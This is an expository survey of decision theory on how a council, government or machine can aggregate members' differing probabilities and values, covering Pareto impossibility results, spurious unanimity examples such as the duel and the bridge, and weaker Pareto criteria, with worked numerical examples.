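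A group whose members share values can use any average of their probabilities without overruling them, but when their values also differ, the theorem allows only probabilities that all of them find plausible. The Commission thus ends up with a narrower range than either government. If Britain claimed to know that the chance was exactly 48%, the Commission would have to use 48% or ignore Britain. A government that exaggerates its certainty can therefore impose its number on everyone else, provided the number lies within their ranges.

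Overlap is also not enough if the council wants to respect its members' doubts. Kurata and Nakamura's original example applies Pareto\* to members who are unsure of the facts. Pareto\* says that if no member ranks f at least as high as g, the group must not do so either. Ann and Bob both think the probability of state A could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Ann can't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform is worth 10 to her at 0.8. Bob can't say so either, because it is worth 10 to him at 0.2. Under Pareto\*, the council must not rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. But with equal weights the reform is worth −20 at every probability, so the council does rank the status quo at least as high, which violates Pareto\*.

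Kurata and Nakamura prove that this problem is general when each member has some private interest. Under Pareto\*, either all members with weight have the same single distribution, or only one member has any weight. A shared belief set doesn't avoid the problem if it contains more than one distribution.

### A small difference in what seems most plausible

Belief sets divide distributions sharply into plausible and implausible. Nakamura allows degrees by using the penalties c(p) of variational preferences, which are zero only for the most plausible distributions. A member ranks f at least as high as g if

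EUₚ(f) + c(p) ≥ EUₚ(g) for every p.

In other words, f may do worse than g under an implausible distribution, as long as the shortfall is no greater than the penalty.

One might expect this to make compromise easier, since two people can now take all the same distributions seriously and differ only in degree. Nakamura proves that the group's penalty must satisfy

c₀(p) ≥ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every member i and every p,

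where αᵢ is member i's weight. The group has to find some distribution most plausible, so its penalty must be zero somewhere. At that distribution, the penalty of every member with weight must be zero too. Unless they all share a most plausible distribution, the group has to ignore somebody.

Suppose Ann's penalty is 100(p − 0.50)² and Bob's is 100(p − 0.51)², where p is the probability of state A. Ann and Bob agree almost perfectly, and neither rules out any value of p. But the council can't give weight to both, because Ann's penalty is zero only at p = 0.50 and Bob's only at p = 0.51.

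The theorem is about exact compliance, and near-compliance is easy in this case. With equal weights, the average of the two penalties is lowest at p = 0.505, where it is 0.0025. If a council uses this average minus 0.0025, so that the lowest value is zero, it can fail to follow a unanimous ranking only when the policy's shortfall exceeds what the average allows by less than 0.0025 of a unit. A slight disagreement still rules out exact compliance, but it isn't much of a reason to ignore Ann or Bob.

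Another drawback of these rankings is that they needn't be transitive. They can allow a small shortfall in each comparison, and over a series of comparisons these shortfalls can add up to one that nobody would excuse in a single step. Nakamura accepts this in order to keep degrees of plausibility. Requiring transitivity would turn the penalties back into ordinary belief sets.

### Letting values depend on the state

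The impossibility theorems also assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This is often unrealistic. In one of Mongin's examples, an adventurous holidaymaker prefers rock climbing to canoeing in good weather, but doesn't care which of the two is on offer in bad weather. If the group's utilities may vary between states as well, it can score policies by

V₀(f) = Σₛ Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ(s)uᵢ(f(s)).

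This is a weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities, so it can't overrule a unanimous preference. With equal weights of 1/2, the reform contributes ½(0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70) = 5 in state A and another 5 in state B. The total is 10, so the council approves the reform.

This council's beliefs are hard to identify. It could give each state a probability of 0.5 and value the reform at 10 in both. It could also give state A a probability of 0.9 and value the reform at about 5.6 there and 50 in state B. Both descriptions give the reform the same expected value, and if the council adjusts its other utilities in the same way, they rank all policies the same way. Mongin concludes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox", because the ranking does not determine the group's probabilities.

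As a remedy, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 that we ask people what they would prefer if the states had given probabilities. From their answers, we can infer how much they value outcomes in each state. We can then use those values and their actual preferences to work out the probabilities they actually assign to the states.

If Ann, Bob and the council answer such questions, and the council must respect unanimity in the hypothetical answers too, the conflict returns. If they all imagine that both states are equally likely, they share their probabilities, so Harsanyi's theorem applies and the council must weigh Ann's values against Bob's in the same proportion in both states. But the formula for V₀ gives Ann's values four times as much weight as Bob's in state A, and a quarter as much in state B. No fixed proportion matches both, so the council must again give one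 person no weight.

Mongin shows that the problem can be limited to some of the states. If the members' utilities are independent in every state in a set, the group must adopt one member's relative probabilities within that set. The group may have more freedom in states where the members' values don't differ enough to meet this condition. For example, if nobody cares what the holidaymakers do in bad weather, there is no conflict to resolve. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) find in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* that the conditions for a compromise between two people remain very restrictive, even when we can identify how their utilities depend on the state.

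A council could refuse to answer the hypothetical questions. Mongin admits that people may not know what they would prefer if they held probabilities they don't believe. But officials often ask advisers and ministers to suppose that a particular forecast is right, and a council that couldn't say what it would do in that case would be hard to advise.

### Adding up each member's own expectations

The formula for V₀ also makes sense without any claim about what the group believes. The council simply adds up how good each member expects a policy to be, using that member's probabilities and utilities:

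W(f) = Σᵢ wᵢ · EUᵢ(f).

The council then avoids the theorems by giving up a single probability distribution and a single utility function. This causes problems when it has to make further decisions after learning something.

Suppose event E happens. Before that, member i's expected utility was the sum, over all the events that might have happened, of the probability of the event times the expected utility of the policy given that event. Only the part about E still matters, so the council should now maximise

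Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(E) · EUᵢ(f | E).

In effect, each member's weight has been multiplied by the probability they gave to E. If state A occurs, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 80% and 20% of the total. The council values the reform at 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 and keeps it. With equal weights, it would value the reform at −20 and repeal it.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers a machine that acts on behalf of several people. It proves that the machine's plan is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, the machine maximizes a weighted sum of each person's expected utility, calculated from that person's own beliefs, and after each observation multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to it. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion, and the rule becomes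 Harsanyi's.

The shift works like a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between two people. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. One is 90% sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each person 20, but giving all of it to whoever was right about the colour gives each an expected value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can give them both an expected value of 27.

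Both people want this arrangement beforehand, but its effects can be harsh. If Ann gives each of five events a probability of 0.8, Bob gives each 0.2, and all five happen, Ann's weight grows to 4⁵ = 1,024 times Bob's. A member who gives an event a probability of zero permanently loses all influence if it happens. When a government averages its advisers' probabilities, it makes sense to trust the worse forecasters less, but here the council also cares less about what happens to them. Critch replies that members who refuse such a scheme are turning down something they all expect to benefit from.

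That reply assumes Ann and Bob know each other's probabilities and still disagree. If Bob has evidence that Ann lacks, she should learn from it before betting against him. Critch suggests she might even give up some weight in exchange for his information. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. Giving Ann all the weight is Pareto optimal too, but Bob would be unlikely to agree to it.

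Members may also gain by lying about their beliefs, a problem Critch lists as unsolved. Suppose both people in the cake example are really 90% sure of red. If they say so, the robot splits the cake and each gets 20. But if one of them claims to be only 79% sure of red, and they start with equal weights, the robot still splits a red cake but gives the liar all of a green one. The liar expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21, and the honest person expects 0.9 × 20 = 18.

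Finally, the members have to keep to the arrangement after some of them have lost. Critch and Russell similarly note that contracts can settle such bets only if the parties honour them afterwards. In state A, Bob loses 70 units of utility from the reform and would like to repeal it. He accepted it because he expected Ann to lose. If their utility scales are comparable, the reform reduces their combined utility by 40 units in either state.

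## Agreement reached for conflicting reasons

In Kurata and Nakamura's example, Ann and Bob both favour the reform, but each expects the other to be the one who loses. Economists call it *spurious unanimity* when people prefer the same policy for conflicting reasons. The Pareto condition applies to such agreement as it does to any other. If a group has no good reason to respect spurious unanimity, the impossibility theorems rest on too strong an assumption.

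### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues give the best-known example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either could back out. Each rates his own victory at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5. A man whose chance of winning is p gains from fighting if

p − 5(1 − p) > 0,

that is, if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both want to fight.

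The two men's true chances of winning add up to 1, so they can't both be above 5/6. If the men agreed on the odds, whatever the odds were, at least one of them would not want the duel. They both want it only because they disagree about who will win as well as who should win, and the two disagreements cancel out.

The Pareto condition implies that society should prefer the duel too. Gilboa and colleagues reject that conclusion. They say that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't say that society should forbid it.

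*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political version. Some voters support an amendment and others oppose it, and each camp believes that more than two thirds of the electorate is on its side. Both camps welcome a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it.

### Mongin's argument

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) explains why such agreement should carry no weight. In his example, an international organisation would pay for a bridge between a poor country and a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. All the poor country's citizens want the bridge, but for conflicting reasons. Some expect it to bring in so many people, products and techniques that the old way of life disappears, and they look forward to that. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience.

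Mongin asks whether this should settle the matter for an outside observer, such as the organisation. His argument has three premises:

1. The observer needs a reason to rank the bridge above no bridge.
2. The citizens' preferences are not in themselves such a reason.
3. The observer may use only the citizens' preferences and their reasons for them, and may not add reasons of her own.

Her reason therefore has to come from the citizens' reasons, but these contradict each other. She can't believe both that the bridge will transform the country and that it will change very little, and she can't tell from the premises which belief to drop. So the agreement doesn't oblige her to favour the bridge or to oppose it.

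Critics of the Pareto condition often rely on the impossibility theorems, which assume that the group maximises expected utility. Mongin argues without that assumption, but he relies on the claim that preferences are not reasons. He defends this claim by pointing out that a preference may express only a taste, and one person's taste for books doesn't entitle libraries to more money. Preferences also differ from well-being, since a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for him.

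An obvious reply is that the observer doesn't have to choose between the two sets of reasons, because both support the bridge. This would be a good reply if she knew that one group was right about everything. But she might trust one group about the facts and share the other's values. In the duel, this makes a large difference. If each man is exactly 85% sure of winning, fighting has the following expected utilities:

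| | First man's utilities | Second man's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| First man's beliefs | 0.10 | −4.10 |
| Second man's beliefs | −4.10 | 0.10 |

An observer who trusts the first man about the odds and cares about the second man's life would consider the duel a terrible idea.

Mongin thinks agreement can be spurious even without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" welcome the end of the old ways but dislike the comfort, because the poor will demand more political power once they are better off. "Sentimentalists" welcome the comfort but regret the loss of the old ways. Each group thinks the effect it likes matters more, so both support the bridge. Mongin again says that the observer shouldn't endorse the bridge merely because they agree.

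This extension is less convincing. Both groups know what they are getting, and many political compromises work this way, as when a budget passes because one party wants the roads and another wants the schools. Conflicting beliefs are a more serious problem. The bridge can't turn out as both groups expect, so at least one of them will get something it never agreed to.

Spurious agreements are also easy to construct. Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms, two people who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will have infinitely many spurious agreements if their probabilities differ at all. Suppose Ann gives an event a probability of 0.60 and Bob gives it 0.55. If they combine it with an independent lottery that succeeds 87% of the time, the chance that both happen is about 52% for Ann and 48% for Bob. Ann can bet that both will happen and Bob can bet against it, and each expects to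 win. A council whose members differ in beliefs and values will therefore always agree spuriously on something, though perhaps not on any policy a government would propose.

### Agreeing on a probability

Even agreement on a single probability can mislead. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back. Everyone knows that a small share of the balls, say 10%, are white. Each person sees only their own ball, and neither hears what the other reports. An observer asks each of them for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two).

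Someone who drew a white ball reports a 10% probability that the number is even, because it is even only if the other ball was also white. Someone who drew a black ball reports 90%. If both report 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Linear pooling would give 10%, whatever the weights.

This problem disappears once the two people hear each other's reports, because each can then make the same inference. Mongin suspects that in more complicated cases they would need many rounds of reports.

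*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses bets on a horse race to describe a related problem, which Mongin and Pivato call *complementary ignorance*. Suppose three horses have equal chances, and one person learns that horse 1 can't win while another learns that horse 2 can't. Each now gives horse 3 an even chance, so each is indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet that pays if horse 1 or horse 2 wins. Between them, they know that horse 3 will win. Geometric pooling gives horse 3 a probability of 1, because it rules out any horse to which either person gives a probability of zero.

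In both examples, the group would do better if its members shared their evidence as well as their conclusions. But experts can still agree for conflicting reasons even when they share all their evidence and hold the same values as the government.

### Experts with the same values

In *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, Hill imagines a central-bank committee considering whether to raise interest rates. The decision depends on whether the rise would do only limited harm to both the labour market and real estate. Laura specialises in the labour market and Ray in real estate.

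| Chance of limited harm to | Laura's view | Ray's view | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Real estate | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Both sectors | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Linear pooling has to keep the 9% on which both members agree. If the committee instead followed each specialist on their own subject and treated the two sectors as independent, as both members do, the probability would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The average also implies a connection between the sectors that neither member believes in, since it gives real estate an 18% chance of limited harm if the labour market does well and an 82% chance if it does badly.

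Experts can't agree for conflicting reasons in the running example, where the only question is whether warming will be severe. Experts 1 and 2 both prefer Protect to Hedge, and so would anyone whose probability of severe warming lies between theirs. Each expert's opinion is a single number, so the government can't combine part of one opinion with part of the other.

*Disagreement Aversion* (Bommier, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) describes a chief executive who consults two experts about a project. All three care only about its expected return.

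| Return | Expert 1's probability | Expert 2's probability |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +10 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both experts expect the project to return 0, the same as doing nothing, so linear pooling and the worst-case rule rate the two options equally. A cautious executive may still decline the project, because Expert 1 may be right that it can't make money and Expert 2 may be right that it could easily lose some. The true expected return would then be below 0.

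Bommier and colleagues distinguish two kinds of consensus. A policy has *utility-consensus* if every expert considers it exactly as good as the same sure outcome. It has *distribution-consensus* if the experts also agree on the probability of each possible outcome. Doing nothing has both kinds, while the project has only utility-consensus. A *disagreement-averse* decision-maker prefers a sure outcome to a policy without distribution-consensus whenever no expert prefers the policy. She must therefore reject the project, but the usual Pareto condition, extended to indifference, doesn't allow her to.

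### Averaging outcomes cautiously

Bommier and colleagues propose a rule for such a decision-maker. For each possible outcome, she asks every expert how likely the policy is to do at least that well. She takes a cautious average of the answers and uses the averaged probabilities to calculate an expected utility. In its simplest form, the rule is

V(f) = u₁ + Σₖ (uₖ − uₖ₋₁) · I(p¹ₖ, …, pⁿₖ), summing from k = 2.

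Here u₁ < u₂ < … are the utilities that policy f may yield, pⁱₖ is expert i's probability that it will yield at least uₖ, and I is the averaging function.

Suppose *I* always gives a weight of 3/4 to the lower of two probabilities. The experts give the project a 100% and a 50% chance of returning at least 0, so the cautious average is 62.5%. They give it a 0% and a 50% chance of returning 10, so the cautious average is 12.5%. The project is then worth −10 + 10 × 0.625 + 10 × 0.125 = −2.5, and the executive turns it down.

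If she applied the same weights to the experts' expected returns, the project would still score 0. Averaging the probabilities separately for each outcome lets her combine Expert 1's pessimism about gains with Expert 2's pessimism about losses. The rule still satisfies a weaker unanimity condition, which requires f to rank at least as high as g if every expert thinks f is at least as likely as g to reach every level of utility.

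The choice between these methods can determine whether caution leads to more or less climate mitigation. In an example from Bommier and colleagues, a government chooses an amount of abatement a, which costs 1.5a². Later damage is 0.5(1 + θ − a)², where θ is climate sensitivity in the model's units. Expert 1 is certain that θ is 1. Expert 2 believes there is a 60% chance that θ is 1.5 and a 40% chance that it is 0, an average of 0.9.

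Expert 1 would choose an abatement of 0.5, and Expert 2 would choose 0.475. Expert 2 expects more damage overall, because high sensitivity does disproportionate harm, but expects slightly less benefit from each extra unit of abatement. A government that cautiously averages expected utilities gives more weight to the expert who expects the worse result, which here is Expert 2, who wants less abatement.

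| Weight on the lower figure | Abatement when averaging expected utilities | Abatement when averaging outcome probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (no caution) | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 3/4 | 0.481 | 0.531 |
| 1 (extreme caution) | 0.475 | 0.575 |

Bommier and colleagues find the same movements in opposite directions when they use a smoother average. The result depends on Expert 2 being more pessimistic than Expert 1 in one respect and more optimistic in another. If one expert is more pessimistic in every respect, greater aversion to ambiguity leads to more abatement in the smooth model too.

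With enough caution, Bommier and colleagues' rule leads to more abatement than either expert recommends. Both experts prefer an abatement level of 0.5 to 0.575, so a government that knew one of them was right could not justify choosing 0.575. Bommier and colleagues accept this but argue that when experts disagree so much, probably none of them is completely right.

Yang agrees that such doubts can justify overruling a panel, but finds unanimity more reasonable when the government trusts its experts. In Yang's example, a policy gains 1 in either of two good states and loses 2 in a bad one. Two experts each give a different good state a probability of 0.9, and both give the bad state 0.1. Both recommend the policy, but a government might doubt that experts who disagree so sharply know enough to judge the bad state unlikely. Bommier and colleagues' rule wouldn't reflect that doubt, because both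 experts give the policy the same chances of gaining 1 and losing 2.

### The case for respecting agreement

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, defends the Pareto condition for people who take risks on their own behalf. Two investors would share the profits of a project that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. Their probabilities match Laura's and Ray's, so each sees a 9% chance of success and expects to lose money. If they averaged their probabilities for each event, they would get 50% for each and 25% for both, and would expect a return of two and a half times their stake.

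Nehring assumes the investors know each other's opinions and have finished arguing. A planner who tells them to invest is telling each of them to risk their own money on a probability they consider wrong. Nehring offers two objections to this. The *pluralist* objection is that reasonable people can disagree, as Savage thought, so their disagreement doesn't show that anyone needs correcting. The *liberal* objection is that people have a right to make their own mistakes in matters of self-interest.

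Respecting agreement also lets people trade. Suppose a coastal town puts the chance of a flood at 10% and an inland town puts it at 5%. The inland town promises to pay the coastal town $100 million if the flood comes, in return for a premium of $12 million. The inland town expects a profit at either probability. A flood would ruin the coastal town, so it would want the cover even at 5%. Mongin's argument gives an observer no reason to endorse the contract, because the towns disagree about the odds and want opposite things from it, yet each town would sign even if it accepted the other's probability.

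Economists often claim that opening a new market increases welfare, but Mongin rightly points out that their argument shows only that people would rather have the market. People who use it to bet against each other, like the duellists, may all want it and still be worse off. But conflicting beliefs alone don't distinguish such bets from the flood insurance.

If agreement doesn't decide the matter, someone else must. A planner who blocks the bridge overrules every citizen, possibly in favour of a combination of beliefs and values that no citizen holds. Mongin's argument doesn't support that, since under it the observer may not add reasons of her own. Gilboa and colleagues worry that if theorists conclude that nobody can aggregate a society's beliefs and values, a party with a narrow majority may feel free to ignore everyone else. They therefore welcome the finding that a weaker Pareto condition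 makes aggregation possible again.

### Self-interest or responsibility

Nehring then supposes that the two investors are trustees of a fund for an under-age heir. The liberal objection no longer applies, because trustees have no right to make mistakes with someone else's money. The pluralist objection is also weaker, because the 25% only summarizes the group members' opinions and nobody is asking either trustee to change their mind. Nehring calls the investors' situation *shared self-interest* and the trustees' *shared responsibility*, and thinks the Pareto condition is compelling only for the investors.

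Nehring argues that if the two events are independent, all the evidence is in the trustees' opinions about each event, and their agreement on 9% adds nothing. The agreement depends on which trustee holds which opinion. If one trustee gave both events 0.9 and the other gave both 0.1, the group would have the same pair of opinions about each event, but the trustees' estimates of the chance of success would be 81% and 1%. The argument fails if a trustee's 9% partly reflects how often similar projects have succeeded, because the 9% is then additional evidence.

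A court can face the same conflict without any probabilities. A defendant owes damages only if he had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. If each of three judges rejects a different point, all three would deny damages, even though two of the three accept each point. Requiring more than a two-thirds majority on each point would avoid the conflict here. But Nehring proves that if a decision depends on five or more points, and no single point is necessary or sufficient, any method that settles the points separately will sometimes overrule a unanimous verdict, unless it always follows one member.

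Nehring thinks that if one of the two people were the trustee and the other only an onlooker, the trustee should follow her own 9% and decline. If they share responsibility, however, they should invest, even though neither has learned anything new. Nehring suggests that a group which accepts responsibility becomes an agent distinct from its members. The difference is hard to accept, because if the onlooker's opinion is good enough to guide the pair, the lone trustee should probably take it seriously too.

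An advisory panel seems a clear case of shared responsibility. Climate scientists may care which policy the government chooses, but the government consults them for their knowledge, not their consent. It is therefore entitled to ask why they agree. Bommier and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't fully delegate decisions to expert committees. Each expert should submit a separate assessment so the government can see where they differ, even when they recommend the same policy.

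A minister could easily abuse this freedom. By choosing whom to believe on each subject, the minister could get 1%, 9% or 81% from Laura's and Ray's opinions. The government should therefore decide whose opinion counts on which subject before it sees the numbers.

A regional council is harder to classify because its members act for other people but may also have stakes of their own. Nehring leaves such mixed cases open. If the bridge affects only the citizens who want it, the distinction supports letting them have it, contrary to Mongin's view. Ann and Bob have a weaker claim to their reform because they are politicians, and much of the loss may fall on voters who never agreed to the bet.

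## Rules that count only some agreements

A council that doesn't have to respect every unanimous preference may be able to take all its members' beliefs and values into account without making one of them a dictator. Economists have proposed several weaker versions of the Pareto condition for this purpose. These versions differ in which agreements count, and this affects what the council itself is allowed to believe.

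### Agreement on the odds

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa and colleagues count an agreement only when it doesn't depend on disputed odds. If all members agree on the probability of each outcome under two policies, and all are indifferent between the policies, the council must be indifferent too. The agreement to duel doesn't count, because the two men disagree about who will win.

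A council that maximises expected utility, as its members do, meets this condition exactly when

u₀ = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + constant, and p₀ = Σᵢ bᵢpᵢ,

where the weights bᵢ add up to 1. The first equation is Harsanyi's theorem, since policies with agreed odds are simply his lotteries. It is more surprising that the council must also average its members' probabilities, because the condition covers only choices on which those probabilities agree.

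The reason is that people who disagree about separate events can still agree about a combination of them. Suppose Expert 1 gives severe warming a probability of 0.1 and a drought next year 0.9, while Expert 2 gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A fair coin decides whether a bet is on severe warming or on the drought. Both experts think the bet's chance of winning is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5, so they value it the same as a bet on a second fair coin. The council must do the same, so its probabilities for severe warming and the drought must add up to 1. Every weighted average of the experts' opinions has this property, but a council that gave both events 0.3 would violate the condition. The full proof needs a finely divided set of states so that there are enough such combinations.

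Ann and Bob's agreement on the reform doesn't count, because they disagree about how likely state A is. A council that averages their probabilities and their utilities with equal weights can therefore reject the reform without violating the condition. Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1968, in which every expert prefers one option but the averages favour another. He thought the averages were right.

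The two sets of weights needn't match. The council could combine Ann's values with Bob's beliefs, which would make the reform worth −50. Some weights could be negative, unless the council also respects strict preferences.

Members can also agree on the odds for conflicting reasons. Dietrich imagines a group whose members all strongly believe that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some believe this because they think government advisers said so and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The condition requires the group to respect choices that depend on this shared belief, even though its members disagree about all the evidence for it.

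The condition is also difficult to apply. Pivato and Tchouante point out that the council needs to know its members' exact probabilities to tell which agreements count, and that the list of these agreements changes as the members learn more.

### Agreement on what is good

Danan and colleagues instead count agreements between people who share values. Their *common-taste condition* applies to two policies only if all members have the same utilities, up to scale, over every outcome that either policy could produce. In the simplest case, there are two possible outcomes, one that everybody likes and one that everybody dislikes. Members can then disagree only about which policy is more likely to produce the outcome they like.

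If there is at least one pair of outcomes that all members rank the same way, the condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs and

P₀ lies inside the convex hull of P₁, …, Pₙ.

The *convex hull* contains every distribution that some member finds plausible, and all weighted averages of these distributions. Unlike the full Pareto condition, this rule does not require the members' belief sets to overlap.

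The table gives the widest range for the chance of 4°C warming that the European Commission may use if it gives weight to both the French and British governments. It does this for the two governments' estimates and again with a narrower French range.

| France's range | Britain's range | Full Pareto condition | Common-taste condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 50% | 10% to 60% |
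| 10% to 30% | 40% to 60% | No range possible | 10% to 60% |

In the first row, the full condition gives more guidance. Suppose the Commission values a programme of flood defences at 7 if warming reaches 4°C and at −4 if it doesn't. If the probability of 4°C warming is between 40% and 50%, the programme's expected utility ranges from 0.4 to 1.5, so the Commission prefers it to doing nothing. If the probability is only known to be between 10% and 60%, the expected utility ranges from −2.9 to 2.6, and the Commission can't rank the two options. In the second row, only the common-taste condition gives any guidance.

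The weaker condition also makes exaggerating one's certainty less effective. If Britain claimed to know that the chance was exactly 48%, the Commission could still use any figure from 10% to 50%.

However, the condition limits only the width of the Commission's range. The Commission could use 10% alone, the lowest figure France considers plausible, and discard everything Britain believes.

### Keeping the members' doubts

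Kurata and Nakamura's Pareto\* principle prevents a group from ranking policy f at least as high as policy g when no member does. Applied to all policies, the principle leads almost to dictatorship, so they restrict it to policies whose outcomes all members value in the same way.

Suppose Ann and Bob both value a reform at 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and the status quo at 0 in both. The reform is then better only if the probability of state A is above 0.7. Ann considers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and Bob considers 0.2 to 0.3 plausible, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Yet the common-taste condition of Danan and colleagues would let the council use 0.8 alone and approve the reform.

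Suppose we pick one distribution from each member's set. Under the restricted Pareto\* principle, the council's set must contain some weighted average of the distributions we picked, whichever they are. For example, if we pick 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, the council's set must include some probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and the reform is worse than the status quo at every probability in that range.

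With the original ranges, the European Commission must include everything from 40% to 50%. For instance, we can pick 45% for both governments, and the only average of 45% and 45% is 45%. If France's range is instead 10% to 30%, we can pick 30% for France and 40% for Britain, so the Commission must include something between those two figures. A single probability such as 35% is then enough, because it lies between any other pair we might pick. Neither government finds 35% plausible, so it is a compromise rather than a shared opinion.

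The Commission can meet both common-taste conditions at once. If all members have the same belief set, the conditions together require the group to adopt exactly that set. That requirement seems right, and Danan and colleagues' condition alone doesn't impose it.

The drawback is that the group often can't rank every pair of policies. Suppose the members share values but none of them can rank f against g. Nobody considers f at least as good as g, so a group with a complete ranking would have to prefer g. By the same reasoning, it would also have to prefer f, which is a contradiction. Kurata and Nakamura suggest completing the ranking in a separate step, for example with the worst-case rule.

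Common-taste agreements are rare among people with different interests, but the group can respect a wider class of agreements without changing either result. Under *Exchange Pareto*, an agreement that f is at least as good as g counts if every member would still hold that view after adopting any other member's beliefs. The flood insurance contract between the coastal and inland towns meets this condition, but the duel doesn't.

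### Could one belief justify the choice?

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues allow a hypothetical belief to do the same job. Policy f *no-betting Pareto dominates* g if two things hold for every member whom the choice affects:

1. The member prefers f to g, given his or her own beliefs.
2. The member would still prefer f to g under some distribution p₀, which must be the same for everyone.

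They contrast a bet with an investment. In the bet, two people each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One gives this a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3, so both expect to win, but no single probability would lead both to bet. In the investment, Agnes has an idea for a company that will either make $10 million or lose the initial $1 million. Barry puts up the money in return for half the profit. Agnes gives success a probability of 0.9 and Barry only 0.3, but Barry would expect to gain at any probability above 1/6, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

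We can apply the second test using only the members' utilities. A suitable p₀ exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected members, there is some state in which their weighted total utility is higher under f than under g. A policy fails if some weighting lowers the total in every state, because the expected total is then lower under any belief and at least one member must lose in expectation. With equal weights, Ann and Bob's original reform averages −20 in both states and the duel averages −2 whoever wins, so both fail.

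The test is practical even when beliefs are private. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a regulator could apply it to trades between pension funds by using standard utility functions for each type of fund, and without asking the managers what they believed.

But the justifying belief may be one that nobody on the council finds plausible. Suppose the duel has a third possible outcome, in which both men miss and become friends, and each values this at 1. Each gives this outcome a 1% chance, his own victory 86% and his opponent's 13%. Both still want to fight, and the duel passes because a belief that they are certain to become friends would justify it for both.

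Requiring p₀ to be an average of the members' beliefs would exclude this case, because no such average makes friendship more than 1% likely. Gilboa and colleagues decline to add this requirement, arguing that if each member may be wrong, we can't rule out that all of them are. Their argument is fair for small errors, but it is a weak reason to approve a duel.

The test's result also depends on how the council divides up its decisions. Ann and Bob could split their reform into two measures. The first affects Ann as the reform would and gives Bob a benefit of 0.1 in either state. The second affects Bob as the reform would and gives Ann 0.1 in either state. If both were certain of state A, both would favor the first measure, and if both were certain of state B, both would favor the second, so both measures pass. Together they amount to the reform plus a bonus of 0.1 for each person, but that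 package fails the test. A council should therefore apply the test to whole packages.

Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the test may be too strict for cautious members who don't rely on a single probability. Suppose one town will receive 10 units of utility in state A and nothing in state B, and another will receive the reverse. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible and use the worst-case rule, so each values its position at 2. If they split their gains equally and each lose 0.1 in the process, both are sure of 4.9. The deal insures both towns, but no single belief would justify it for both, because their total falls from 10 to 9.8 in either state.

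### Does the verdict hold under every reasonable belief?

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts from a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz thought the filling was natural with probability 0.9, and Wilson with probability 0.1. The loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would replace it for $50.

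| | Natural filling | Artificial filling | Expected gain, by own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz | $50 | −$100 | $35 |
| Wilson | −$100 | $50 | $35 |
| Total | −$50 | −$50 | |

The no-betting test doesn't rank the bet above not betting, because no single probability would lead both men to expect a gain. Since both men prefer to bet, it doesn't rank the two options the other way either. A planner using this test would know only that the men's agreement is no reason to approve the bet.

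Brunnermeier and colleagues' *belief-neutral* test ranks f above g if f's expected total utility is at least as high as g's under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. The reasonable beliefs are all the weighted averages of the members' own. If we measure both men's utility in dollars, the bet loses the two men $50 in total whatever was in the pillow, so not betting ranks higher.

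A planner who gave Stiglitz's gains enough extra weight could still favour the bet under Stiglitz's belief. A second version of the test avoids choosing weights. By Stiglitz's odds, the bet gives him an expected gain of $35 and Wilson an expected loss of $85. Both would do better if Wilson gave Stiglitz $80 and they left the pillow alone. Under every reasonable belief, some payment would leave both men better off than the bet, so the bet is inefficient.

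The two tests differ because the belief-neutral one ignores whether people want the bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic. They assume the planner knows that somebody's beliefs are distorted but doesn't know whose, which is a strong assumption given Savage's view that reasonable people may disagree. The planner should also check that the two men aren't betting for fun, because their enjoyment might be worth the price of the pillow.

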